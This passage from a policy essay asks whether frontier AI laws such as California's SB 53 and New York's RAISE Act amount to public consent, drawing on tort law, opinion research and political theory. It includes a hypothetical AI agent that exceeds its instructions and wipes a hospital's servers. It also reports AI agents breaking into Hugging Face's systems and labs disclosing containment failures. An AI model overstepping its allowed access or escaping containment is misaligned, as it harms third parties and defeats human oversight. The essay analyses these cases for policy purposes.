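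*Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, decided ten weeks after *Vermont Yankee*, concerned a nearly finished dam that threatened a fish called the snail darter. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibited federal agencies from wiping out an endangered species. Congress kept funding the dam after it learned about the fish, and members of its appropriations committees had written that they wanted the dam completed. The Court stopped the project anyway. Judges are very reluctant to find that a later law has silently repealed an earlier one, and even more reluctant when the later law only provides money. In 1979 Congress expressly exempted the dam, and the Tennessee Valley Authority finished it.

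In both cases, somebody wanted to read a statute as implicitly removing a protection that the law already gave, to an accused employee in one and an endangered fish in the other. A developer that cites SB 53 against an injured person is asking a court to do much the same. The cases do not show that frontier training also needs explicit authorization, because both concerned public bodies, which need a legal power to act, whereas private companies do not.

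### A hospital sues a developer

Suppose a large developer releases a frontier model in California. The company has published its framework, followed it, and filed every report on time. A hospital hires a contractor to check its network, and the contractor uses an AI agent built on the model. The agent goes beyond its instructions and wipes the hospital's servers. The emergency department closes for two days, and the damage comes to $20 million. The hospital sues the developer for negligence and public nuisance.

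The developer's lawyers say the Legislature considered frontier models, knew the models might cause harm, and chose to let companies release them under published frameworks. They argue that the company did what legislators asked, so a jury shouldn't now decide that it should have done something else.

This is a version of the regulatory-compliance defence, in which a defendant argues that it acted properly because it followed the rules. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, concluded in its 1965 restatement of tort law that a defendant who obeys a statute can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be negligent.

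Courts sometimes make an exception. In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), a child became gravely ill after taking aspirin with warnings only in English, which his mother could not read. California's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had not been negligent in leaving out Spanish. Legislators and regulators had specifically required English, and the court thought they were better placed to decide about other languages, so it adopted their standard as the standard of care.

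The developer would like the same treatment, but SB 53 contains little that a court could adopt as a standard, because each company sets its own in its framework. If following the framework were a complete defence, a company could decide in advance what it would be liable for. The hospital's loss also falls far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so it is hard to argue that legislators approved the risk of such a loss when they passed the law.

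The savings clause preserves rights and remedies under existing law, which rules out the broadest form of the defence, that SB 53 has replaced negligence law for frontier models. The developer can still show the jury its framework, test results and outside evaluators' reports as evidence of care, but the hospital can use the same documents. If the developer's testers had warned that the model tended to exceed its instructions, the report that satisfied the statute might help the hospital prove that the harm was foreseeable.

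A court would probably not infer permission in spite of the clause, even though the tobacco majority did so in spite of the 1997 statute. The 1997 clause preserved whatever authority the FDA had, "if any", and the parties disagreed about whether it had any. But nobody disputes that Californians could sue for negligence before SB 53. The clause here is also in the statute the developer relies on, which makes it difficult to treat that statute as incompatible with such claims.

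The nuisance claim raises the question of authorization more directly. Under California's Civil Code, nothing done "under the express authority of a statute" can be a nuisance, but the state's courts read this narrowly. In *Varjabedian v. City of Madera* (1977), a family complained about the smell from a city sewage plant, and the city replied that statutes allowed it to run one. California's Supreme Court held that general permission to treat sewage did not cover the smell at the family's home. The defendant had to show that legislators had contemplated "the doing of the very act which occasions the injury". SB 53 does not give even general permission to release models, so the developer would lose this argument with or without a savings clause. The hospital would still have to persuade the court that releasing software can be a public nuisance.

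If the same accident happened at a hospital in Albany in 2027, when the RAISE Act will be in force, the developer would have a slightly better argument, because it would have filed the statement without which it may not operate a frontier model in New York. It could say that the state had put it on an official list and taken its money. But New York's highest court applied a test like California's in 1886, in a case where a railway company had put an engine house beside a woman's home and claimed that its statutory powers covered the smoke and noise. The developer's statement lists its addresses and owners, which gives officials no occasion to consider what its model might do to a hospital, and the RAISE Act has a savings clause too.

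The Legislature's attitude might matter more when a judge chooses a remedy. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), New York's highest court found that a cement plant was a nuisance to its neighbours but let it stay open if the company paid them for the lasting harm. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. A judge asked to take a frontier model off the market might similarly note that legislators expected such models to remain available, and order the developer to pay damages instead. That order would let the developer keep operating, but it would not mean that anyone had approved the harm.

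Even a real licence would not necessarily defeat the hospital's claim. Karen Silkwood worked at a federally licensed plutonium plant in Oklahoma, and plutonium from the plant contaminated her at home. A jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law, even though federal officials had found that the company mostly complied with their rules. Companies do better when Congress expressly displaces state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Court rejected a patient's claims over a heart catheter because the FDA had approved that device and the statute barred states from adding requirements. A federal AI law could protect developers in the same way if it combined approval of each model with broad enough preemption.

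California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may give a court an early chance to consider some of these arguments. OpenAI could cite the state official's conclusion that SB 53 did not require a report of the incident. That would help against a claim that the company failed to report, but it would be a poor answer to the allegation that its safeguards were inadequate, because they could have been inadequate even if the law did not require a report.

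## Whether regulating an activity makes people accept it

Critics of frontier AI laws fear that the public will mistake regulation for endorsement and become more willing to accept the industry. Congress had the same fear about cigarettes in 2009. Experiments could test whether regulation makes an industry seem more legitimate.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that frontier AI developers must follow certain rules makes them more likely to say the companies should continue than if they were told nothing. The closest experiments concern AI that diagnoses patients.

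### Medical AI with official approval

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where a booth would photograph their rash and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs of visits, which varied at random in how well the AI performed, who had approved it, what data it had learned from and whether a clinician was present.

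FDA approval made people 11 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. A clinician's presence added 18 points, and using an AI that outperformed specialists, rather than one that did worse than a general practitioner, added 33 points. Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a private medical centre, added as much as FDA approval, so people may be responding to any respected body that vouches for a product, whether or not the law is involved.

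Every visit offered in the experiment used AI, so participants could not turn it down, which limits what the experiment can show about acceptance. Approval also raised people's ratings of how much they would trust each diagnosis, but someone can trust one AI system more than another and still not want to use either.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, studied a more ordinary decision. They showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. When patients rated the labels one at a time, four kinds of information increased their trust in the app and their intention to use it: regulatory approval, good performance, oversight by a doctor and an advantage over usual care. Each multiplied the odds of a higher rating by between 1.47 and 1.73, which would raise a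 50% chance of giving at least a certain rating to about 60%. The patients were volunteers from a research registry, so they may have been unusually comfortable with medical technology.

These results support the critics' prediction only in part. FDA officials review a device before approving it, so patients are sensible to trust it more once it is approved. Under SB 53, no official reviews a model before release. People would be wrong to give a frontier model the same extra trust because California requires its developer to publish documents, but neither experiment shows that people would do this. A useful test would describe a licence to one group, a disclosure duty to another and no rules to the rest.

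In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (2025), participants compared companies that differed in five respects. They trusted a company more if it followed national or international guidelines, but they cared more about whether it explained its technology and listened to the public. SB 53 might therefore affect trust mainly through what companies disclose. Those disclosures could reduce trust, since an honest report on how a model might escape control is unlikely to reassure people.

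In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. Every proposal was a form of regulation, so the experiment cannot show whether regulation makes AI itself more acceptable.

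In a 2024 British survey, 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, 10 points more than in 2022–23, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. But people often predict their own reactions badly, and they can also say yes to show that they want regulation. *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* reports that people who were comfortable with an AI tool for diagnosing eye disease were more likely to want the FDA to approve it. Such a correlation does not show that regulation makes people comfortable.

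Critics also worry that a weak law will reduce demand for a strong one. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements is strongly related to whether people think existing rules are adequate. If SB 53 convinced Californians that the rules were now adequate, they might stop asking for more. That is plausible, but the finding is another correlation, and nobody in the study was told about a new law.

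### What people learned from the Supreme Court

Better evidence on how official decisions affect opinion comes from research on same-sex marriage. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), by the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, examined whether a ruling changes what people think or only what they believe others think (the perceived norm).

*Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment run before the Court decided *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015. Researchers gave 1,673 people a made-up expert forecast that the Court probably would, or probably would not, rule for same-sex marriage. Those who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and they became more supportive themselves.

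Tankard and Paluck also surveyed a separate group of 1,063 people five times around the real decision. According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), people believed straight after the ruling that public support was higher and would keep growing, whatever their politics, and this change was still present weeks later. This time, their own attitudes did not change.

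Members of the research team later wrote in *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* (Behavioral Scientist) that this jump was twice the increase in personal support over the previous 15 years. Personal support had risen by about 20 percentage points in that time, so the claim is hard to take literally. They may have meant twice the average yearly increase.

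If frontier AI laws work in the same way, someone who distrusts the industry will still distrust it after SB 53, but may conclude that everyone else has accepted it. That would still matter, because people who think they are alone are less likely to object. This effect is narrower than the one critics usually have in mind, and probably more realistic.

The effect on perceived norms may also not depend on the decision itself. *Obergefell* set off celebrations across the country, and people could have learned the norm from those. When the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, the public reaction was largely hostile. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, by Clark, Paluck and colleagues, compared surveys from before and after the ruling. Respondents' estimates of how many Americans favoured legal abortion rose by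 2.4 points among people interviewed repeatedly and by 2.0 points in separate samples, while their own views hardly changed. The researchers think people were reacting to news of the opposition. Hardly anyone celebrated or marched when Newsom signed SB 53, so on this account it should have had little effect on perceived norms.

The *Dobbs* surveys also measured the Court's perceived legitimacy, which fell by about 11 points among Democrats and rose by about 8 among Republicans. An official decision can therefore change what people think of the institution far more than what they think of the activity.

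The other result is that, after the ruling on a ban on abortion after 15 weeks, people's average estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb fell from above 15 weeks to below it. The legal limit was not meant as an estimate of survival, which is very rare before about 22 weeks. People might similarly take a threshold of 10^26 operations to mean that models trained with fewer are safe. This makes Newsom's worry about "a false sense of security" look more reasonable, although nobody seems to have tested it for AI.

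### Local laws and imposed ones

McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019) describes a study of a longer period. Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues used about a million people's answers over 12 years on Project Implicit, a website where visitors can measure their own biases. Anti-gay bias was already steady or falling in most places. After a state legalised same-sex marriage, bias fell about twice as fast. In the 15 states that had not legalised it before *Obergefell*, bias rose immediately after the ruling.

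The researchers suggested that people may react against a law they see as "imposed upon the local culture" (quoted in Courthouse News). If so, Californians might accept frontier AI development more readily under their own state's law than under a federal law that overrode it.

Visitors to Project Implicit choose to take the test, so they are not a random sample. Hehman acknowledged that the effect may run in both directions, since states where attitudes were already improving had more reason to change the law. "Local" decisions were not always democratic. The change in Massachusetts came from its highest court, so the comparison is better evidence about state versus national decisions than about elected versus unelected ones.

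Badgett, Carpenter and colleagues conclude in *A review of the effects of legal access to same-sex marriage* that attitudes mostly improved after legalisation, but that studies disagree about backlash. They also warn that the usual method for comparing states that change their laws at different times can, in bad cases, make a positive effect look negative or a negative one look positive. Most of the research they reviewed was published before statisticians had fixed this problem.

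The biggest problem with applying all the marriage research to frontier AI is that the courts and legislatures explicitly allowed couples to marry who could not marry before. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not permit AI development as clearly. If explicit permission does not change most people's own opinions, a duty to publish a framework is unlikely to have more effect.

### What Americans want done about AI

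Most Americans have not come to accept the pace of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published in October 2026, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that a similar share rated protecting American workers as that important, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

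Someone who wants no more frontier models and someone who wants them a year later would both answer "too fast" if asked about the pace of AI development. A CBS News poll in September examined this difference, and according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow development but not stop it. That is roughly Wiener's position and very different from the industry's practice.

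Regulation so far has not convinced most Americans that the government is doing enough about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, soon after SB 53 took effect, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, while 42% expected it to be bad. However, opinion might have been worse without the state laws, and many respondents had probably never heard of them.

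These figures are national, so they cannot show whether opinion changed in California or New York. Even a good before-and-after poll in either state would prove little about the law's effect, because other events could also have changed opinion. Since Newsom signed SB 53, Californians have heard about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a campaign over data centres and many predictions about their jobs. Opinion was also changing before then. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey and found that acceptance of AI had fallen between them.

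Researchers could compare the change in public acceptance in California with that in a similar state that has no such law. That would remove the effect of national news, but they would still need enough Californians who knew the law existed. In New York, they have until 1 January 2027 to measure acceptance before the RAISE Act takes effect, although anyone following the subject has known about the act for more than a year.

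The European case is harder to assess because the AI Act applies in every member state and its rules arrived in stages, so it is unclear which date should count as "after". The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* reports a survey across 25 countries in which about half of respondents thought the EU could manage AI responsibly, more than said so of the United States or China. Large majorities agreed in Germany and the Netherlands. However, this is one survey taken at one time, and people may trust the EU on AI because they trust it on most things.

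### Humane war

Scholars in other fields have argued for decades that rules about how to do something make people stop asking whether to do it. In *The Legitimation of Violence*, Jochnick and Normand (1994) made this argument about the laws of war. They argued that the states that wrote those laws deliberately allowed whatever they thought militarily necessary, so the laws prevented little violence and made the rest look lawful and respectable. Their main recent example was the 1991 war against Iraq, which, they wrote, was remembered as "one of the cleanest and most legal wars in history" despite disastrous long-term consequences for Iraqi civilians.

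Lawyers separate *jus ad bellum*, the rules on whether a state may go to war, from *jus in bello*, the rules on how it fights. A recent version of the critique is that debate about how a war is fought crowds out debate about whether to fight it. An essay in the New Statesman (2026) argues that this happened with Gaza in October 2023, when American leaders discussed how humanely Israel would fight but not whether the assault should happen or when it must end.

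Something like this could happen with AI. After the Hugging Face attack, California officials discussed whether the incident met SB 53's reporting threshold, a question about compliance. But Wiener and others also called for slower development, and a moratorium bill followed. Within a year, then, legislators were considering whether development should continue, despite having SB 53 in place.

Defenders of the laws of war can accept that governments use them for show. *The Dismal History of the Laws of War* (2011) repeats an observation by the Yale law professor Paul Kahn that these laws multiplied in the same century that war became more destructive than ever before. Aircraft and artillery are a more likely cause of that destruction than treaties, though nobody can test what would have happened without the treaties. Bunk's *Oh the Humanity*, a review of Samuel Moyn's book *Humane*, argues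 that power without restraint is terrifying and that "containing it, even at the margins, is no small feat". Rules that lead captors to feed a prisoner instead of shooting him benefit the prisoner, even if they also improve the captors' reputation.

### Humane farming

Gary Francione, a Rutgers law professor who wants people to stop using animals altogether, makes the equivalent claim about animal welfare laws. He argued in a 2010 book that these laws neither end nor reduce animal use and only make society more comfortable with it, according to Rutgers University's *Rutgers–Newark Law School Professor Gary Francione Argues Abolitionist Position in New Book*. *A Short Essay on the Meaning of “New Welfarism”*, from his Abolitionist Approach, adds the moral objection that nobody would campaign for a more humane version of a serious human rights violation.

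His factual evidence is thin. In Abolitionist Approach's *A “Very New Approach” or Just More New Welfarism?*, he cites news stories about former vegetarians who eat meat again because they think farms have improved, and 200 years of welfare laws that have not led to abolition. The stories show that some people reason this way, but not how many. Demand for meat could also have grown over those 200 years even if welfare laws had no effect on it, since there are now far more people and most of them can afford more meat.

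The campaigners Francione criticises think that reform makes larger changes more likely. In *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism*, he quotes Ingrid Newkirk, who called welfare a "springboard into animal rights", and Henry Spira, who warned that people who push for all or nothing get nothing. *Francione vs Friedrich* (2013) recounts a debate that year in which Bruce Friedrich, another campaigner, cited research from Kansas suggesting that humane reforms had reduced demand for animal products. Friedrich also objected to judging reforms only by their effect on demand, since opponents of the death penalty don't reject better prisons for fear that voters will grow comfortable with executions.

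Friedrich's moral point is persuasive, but the research is weaker support than it sounds. Francione's *Science Weighs In* (2011) disputed the methods of *Impacts of Animal Well-Being and Welfare Media on Meat Demand*, a study that welfare campaigners were citing. As its title indicates, the study was about media coverage. Shoppers learn from coverage during a campaign that animals are suffering, then take a law passed at the end as a sign that somebody has dealt with the problem, so the campaign could cut demand and the law could bring it back. Research on AI would also have to separate the effect of the campaign from that of the law. During the fight over SB 1047, Californians heard that a model might help to cause mass casualties, which may have alarmed some of the people whom SB 53 later reassured.

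## The arguments for and against treating these laws as consent

Surveys can measure whether people accept frontier AI, but not whether anyone entitled to consent to it on their behalf has done so. Writers who dispute whether laws like SB 53 amount to consent mostly disagree about whose consent would count and whether private companies need consent at all.

### The mandate argument

Voters elected the legislators who passed these laws. Those legislators considered the risk that frontier models might help to kill many people or escape control, and wrote it into their statutes. They could have banned development but chose to impose conditions on it. On this view, the laws give development a democratic mandate, and people who wanted a ban lost an ordinary political dispute.

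OpenAI has come close to arguing this. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, it wrote that democratic processes should settle the pace of AI innovation. It also cited SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of a consensus, which it said Congress should adopt. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) replied that lawmakers need to be able to develop policy themselves, because merely "ratifying private companies' proposals" would not be democratic in spirit. This is a good objection to Congress copying the blueprint, but it applies less well to SB 53, which drew on a report by the governor's own experts. Still, SB 53 largely required what the big developers were already doing.

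The mandate argument holds that voters authorized their representatives to make laws, and that the representatives then authorized frontier development. *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II*, by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1964), bears on the first step. It explains that for Thomas Hobbes a representative is simply someone to whom others have given the right to act. He uses the right as he likes, and those who gave it to him have to answer for what he does. If that were all there was to representation, an election result would be strong evidence of a mandate.

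Pitkin thought Hobbes's definition was incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she later distinguished formal representation (how representatives get and lose office) from substantive representation (whether they serve the people they act for). Formal authorization shows only that a legislator holds her seat properly, not that she represents her voters well.

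Critics of the industry could argue that these laws fail the substantive test, since most Americans say AI is developing too fast. But theorists disagree about whether a representative should do what people say they want or what is good for them. A legislator who expects AI to cure diseases could say she serves her voters' interests better by supporting its development than by following the polls.

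The Encyclopedia also describes political scientist Jane Mansbridge's work on accountability, which can mean that representatives explain what they did and why. Governor Newsom gave such an explanation when he vetoed SB 1047. New York's senators gave none when they repealed the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases without a single speech, so their constituents have little basis for holding them accountable.

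The second step, from passing a law to authorizing development, has a problem that better representatives would not solve. Suppose legislators can choose only between regulated and unregulated development, and nobody has proposed stopping it. A member who prefers any development to none, but would like it regulated, votes for the bill. A member who would rather stop development, but prefers regulated development to unregulated, also votes for it. Because the roll call doesn't distinguish between them, even a unanimous vote for SB 53 would have been consistent with every member preferring a ban.

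Those who see these laws as a mandate for AI development can answer that any member of California's Legislature could have introduced a moratorium in 2025, and if none thought it worth the trouble, it probably had little support. This is a reasonable inference about what legislators wanted, but it applies poorly to the EU, where members of Parliament cannot normally introduce bills.

MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, offers another explanation for missing policy options. She argues that both American parties depend on the same wealthy donors, which has narrowed the policies either can pursue to those the donors will tolerate. Her example is Colorado's AI Act, which lost its duty of care and its ban on algorithmic discrimination after more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked against it. If she is right, the absence of a ban from the agenda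 reflects the preferences of donors as well as voters.

However, her example shows lobbyists weakening a law, not keeping a ban off the agenda. Donors also did not stop legislators from introducing SB 11, California's moratorium bill. The defeat of that bill would be much better evidence of a mandate than SB 53 is.

### Whether private companies need permission at all

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would say that looking for a mandate is a mistake. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he contrasts two legal defaults. "Permissionless innovation" generally lets developers go ahead without prior approval, while "permissioned innovation" generally requires them to get it first. He told the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that permissionless innovation "is just about freedom", and he calls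 the alternative the "mother, may I" approach.

No legislature voted to authorize the spreadsheet, and hardly anybody thinks one should have. Thierer can therefore agree with the industry's critics that SB 53 does not authorize frontier AI, but he would deny that frontier AI needs legislative authorization.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo and Russell would keep Thierer's default unless someone can make a compelling case against it. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* makes an exception for a technology that poses a concrete, near-term threat, and says that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses in other cases. Someone has to judge whether the case is compelling or the threat is concrete. If a legislature does that, it is deciding whether the technology may go ahead, and Thierer's default was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

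Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, makes a related case against broad rules. He writes that AI is obviously risky, but so are electricity, aviation, pharmaceuticals and "teenagers with driver's licenses", and the harder question is where the risk lies and whether a proposed rule is aimed there. This is good advice about drafting, but his examples weaken it as an argument against requiring permission, because drug companies, airlines and teenage drivers all need a licence or approval before they start.

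The main objection to Thierer is that freedom to innovate does not normally include freedom to put other people in grave danger without asking them. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as giving someone else a right to act in an area where normally only the person consenting is free to act. A company that writes a spreadsheet does not enter anyone else's area, but OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in the test. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures that summer.

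Thierer could reply that the law already deals with this, because Hugging Face can sue and prosecutors can bring charges if someone has committed a crime. That reply is fair when the victim survives and the company can pay, but weak for the mass deaths that SB 53 and the RAISE Act describe. No damages would compensate the dead, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any developer.

The objection could also rule out driving to work, which puts pedestrians at some risk without their consent. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher suggested distinguishing risks that people impose on each other from risks that run only one way. Drivers impose roughly similar risks on one another, while someone who keeps a reservoir above a neighbour's mine imposes a risk that the neighbour does not return. Frontier developers are more like the reservoir owner, because most people who would die in an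 AI catastrophe have never exposed Anthropic or OpenAI to a comparable risk.

Even so, a duty to justify a risk is different from a duty to get consent for it. A developer might justify the risk by showing that the benefits are large and widely shared, much as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had auditors weigh benefits against catastrophic risk. Refusing permission can also do harm. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that a precautionary approach takes irreversible harm seriously, but may push development to places with less oversight and delay useful inventions. So Thierer's critics have a good case that frontier developers owe the public a justification, but they need a further argument to show that it must take the form of a vote.

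### Silence as consent

Another argument for consent is that the public may have tacitly agreed to frontier AI. People have heard about it for several years, many use it, and they have not made their governments stop it.

Simmons thinks tacit consent is real and fairly common, at least outside politics. He imagines a chairman who ends a board meeting by moving the next one from Thursday to Tuesday at 8:00 and asking, "Any objections?" The members say nothing. They have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", and now have to turn up on Tuesday. Silence works here because it meets five conditions:

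1. It is clear that consent is called for, and the people concerned know it.
2. There is a definite period for objecting, and they know how to object.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for them.

If a chairman accepted objections only from members who could do a perfect back handspring, the members' silence would not count as consent. It would still count if they stayed silent merely because they were nervous about speaking up to him.

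The public's silence about frontier AI meets the last condition for most people, since they live in a democracy and can criticise the industry with little to fear. It falls well short of the other conditions. Nobody has asked Californians whether frontier development may go ahead, so few could have known that their silence would count as consent. They could have objected to SB 53 while it was before the Legislature, but a successful objection would only have blocked the disclosure rules. There has also been no deadline for objecting to the development itself.

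The fourth condition is harder to judge. People can easily write to a legislator or refuse to use a chatbot, but those who refuse still face the same catastrophic risk as everyone else. Plato's *Crito* describes a better arrangement, in which any Athenian who disliked the city's laws could take his property and leave. Simmons finds this more plausible than John Locke's view that merely living in a country or travelling on its highways counts as consent. People who object to a risk that covers the whole planet can't avoid it by leaving.

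Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that only "imply" it. An act may imply consent by showing that a person would have agreed if asked, by making it irrational to refuse, or by creating the same duties as consent would. Someone who uses Claude all day and recommends it to friends might well have agreed to frontier AI if asked, but nobody has asked them. Users may also owe something in fairness for the benefits they receive, just as people who join a baseball game should accept the umpire's decisions. But it is hard to see why using this year's model would oblige anyone to accept the dangers of next year's, and the fairness argument doesn't apply to people who don't use AI.

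Some philosophers are less strict than Simmons. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a lawyer might, as a reasonable presumption that evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Cíbik also writes that rulers lose legitimacy when a substantial part of the population starts to dissent actively, even if nothing has changed legally.

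Both were writing about political authority, and companies are not governments. If their accounts extend to frontier AI, they favour the industry at first, but less so as opposition grows. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, sees the laboratories' "social license" as already under strain and points to growing opposition to data centres. Poll answers are weaker evidence of active dissent than protests are, but they might be enough to rebut Davis's presumption.

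Simmons's argument is also hard to use against frontier AI laws in particular. He denies that voting is a sign of consent, because an ordinary voter may not intend to consent to anything. By that standard, the British public did not consent to embryo research either, despite the free votes of 1990. Democratic authorization is a lower standard, because it does not require each citizen's personal agreement.

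### Risks to people who have no vote

A body may have the right to decide for its own citizens but not for others. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate the problem with a novel by Neal Stephenson, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere with an enormous gun to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Suppose Americans fully supported him because they expected to benefit. Fung and Gray ask whether the people who would lose should have a say.

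One objection to treating frontier AI laws as consent is that the risk is worldwide. A model developed in a California data centre might escape control and harm people in other countries. Even if Californians voted for frontier development in a referendum, by any margin, they could not consent on behalf of someone in Lagos.

The objection rests on the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The philosopher Robert Goodin, one of the principle's leading defenders, asks in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) why we vote with our neighbours. He answers that people who live near one another usually have more frequent, more certain, deeper and wider-ranging dealings than people who live far apart. Living nearby matters only because it goes with those dealings. People now also affect distant strangers in these ways, so the same reasoning supports giving those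 strangers a vote.

The obvious objection to the all-affected principle is that it would disqualify most legislation. American farm subsidies affect farmers in Africa, and European rules affect factories in Asia. Fung and Gray recall that the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought the principle was probably the best available, quoted a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in American elections. They also report that Goodin argued in 2007 for giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but argues that the principle then can't do its original job of determining who belongs in which electorate, because everyone would belong to the same one. If no national law has proper authority, saying that SB 53 lacks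 it is a weak criticism.

Some defenders of the all-affected principle propose narrower versions of it. Goodin suggests that foreigners might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federal systems already divide subjects between levels of government. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, ties inclusion to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would certainly affect those interests, while a farm subsidy might not. Defenders of these versions can therefore treat catastrophic AI risk as a special case without calling every trade rule illegitimate.

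People can also have influence without a vote. Fung and Gray count a duty on decision-makers to consider outsiders' interests as a weaker form of influence, and SB 53 does a little of this because its definition of catastrophic risk does not limit the 50 deaths or injuries to Californians. They also describe a modest use of the principle, as an early warning that a decision needs a closer look when people who cannot influence it suffer from it. Used this way, the principle is a reason to want an international agreement on frontier AI, but it does not make California's law invalid in the meantime.

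A ban would affect foreigners too. If frontier AI would have produced a malaria vaccine, people in Lagos would lose that benefit under a California ban, also without being asked. Supporters of a ban can reply that we usually need people's permission to endanger them but not to withhold a benefit from them. That seems right about individuals, but governments often reject this distinction when they weigh large benefits against large risks. Goodin's principle does not settle the matter because it identifies only who should decide, not what should happen until they do.

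### Consent in stages

Most of these arguments treat consent as something a public has either given or not. On a more forgiving view, a mandate comes in degrees. Disclosure laws show people what companies are doing, registration lets officials know whom to question, and review gives someone the power to refuse. Each stage would make continued development more of a public choice. *Radical Optionality* offers some support for this view, since Winter and Bullock want governments to preserve their ability to act later instead of leaving AI to the market or stopping it now.

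Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who, after three months of training, would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. The government would then buy only models trained on one of them. This would give ordinary people real influence over what models are like, but the council could not decide that there should be no new models. Frazier himself warns of "participation washing", in which public consultation becomes a token exercise.

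The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, would make public consent a condition of developing superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on development until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

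The argument for asking the public first is that consent in stages works only if the public can still refuse at the last stage. A surgeon who explains an operation step by step after cutting the patient open has not obtained consent. If superintelligence might be impossible to control once it exists, a power to review it that takes effect a year later is useless.

It is unclear what would count as buy-in. The institute published a poll alongside the Statement in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% "don’t want a race to superintelligence", apparently by counting everyone outside the 5%. If opinion reversed, a similar poll might be said to satisfy the second condition. Simmons would call that consent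 only in the sense of an attitude, not an act. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI", meaning AI with roughly human abilities, so that people would not get angry and stop the company from building it. A successful campaign could produce strong buy-in, but under the Statement somebody would still have to lift the prohibition. If a legislature voted to do so, that vote would be a much clearer authorization than any law now in force.

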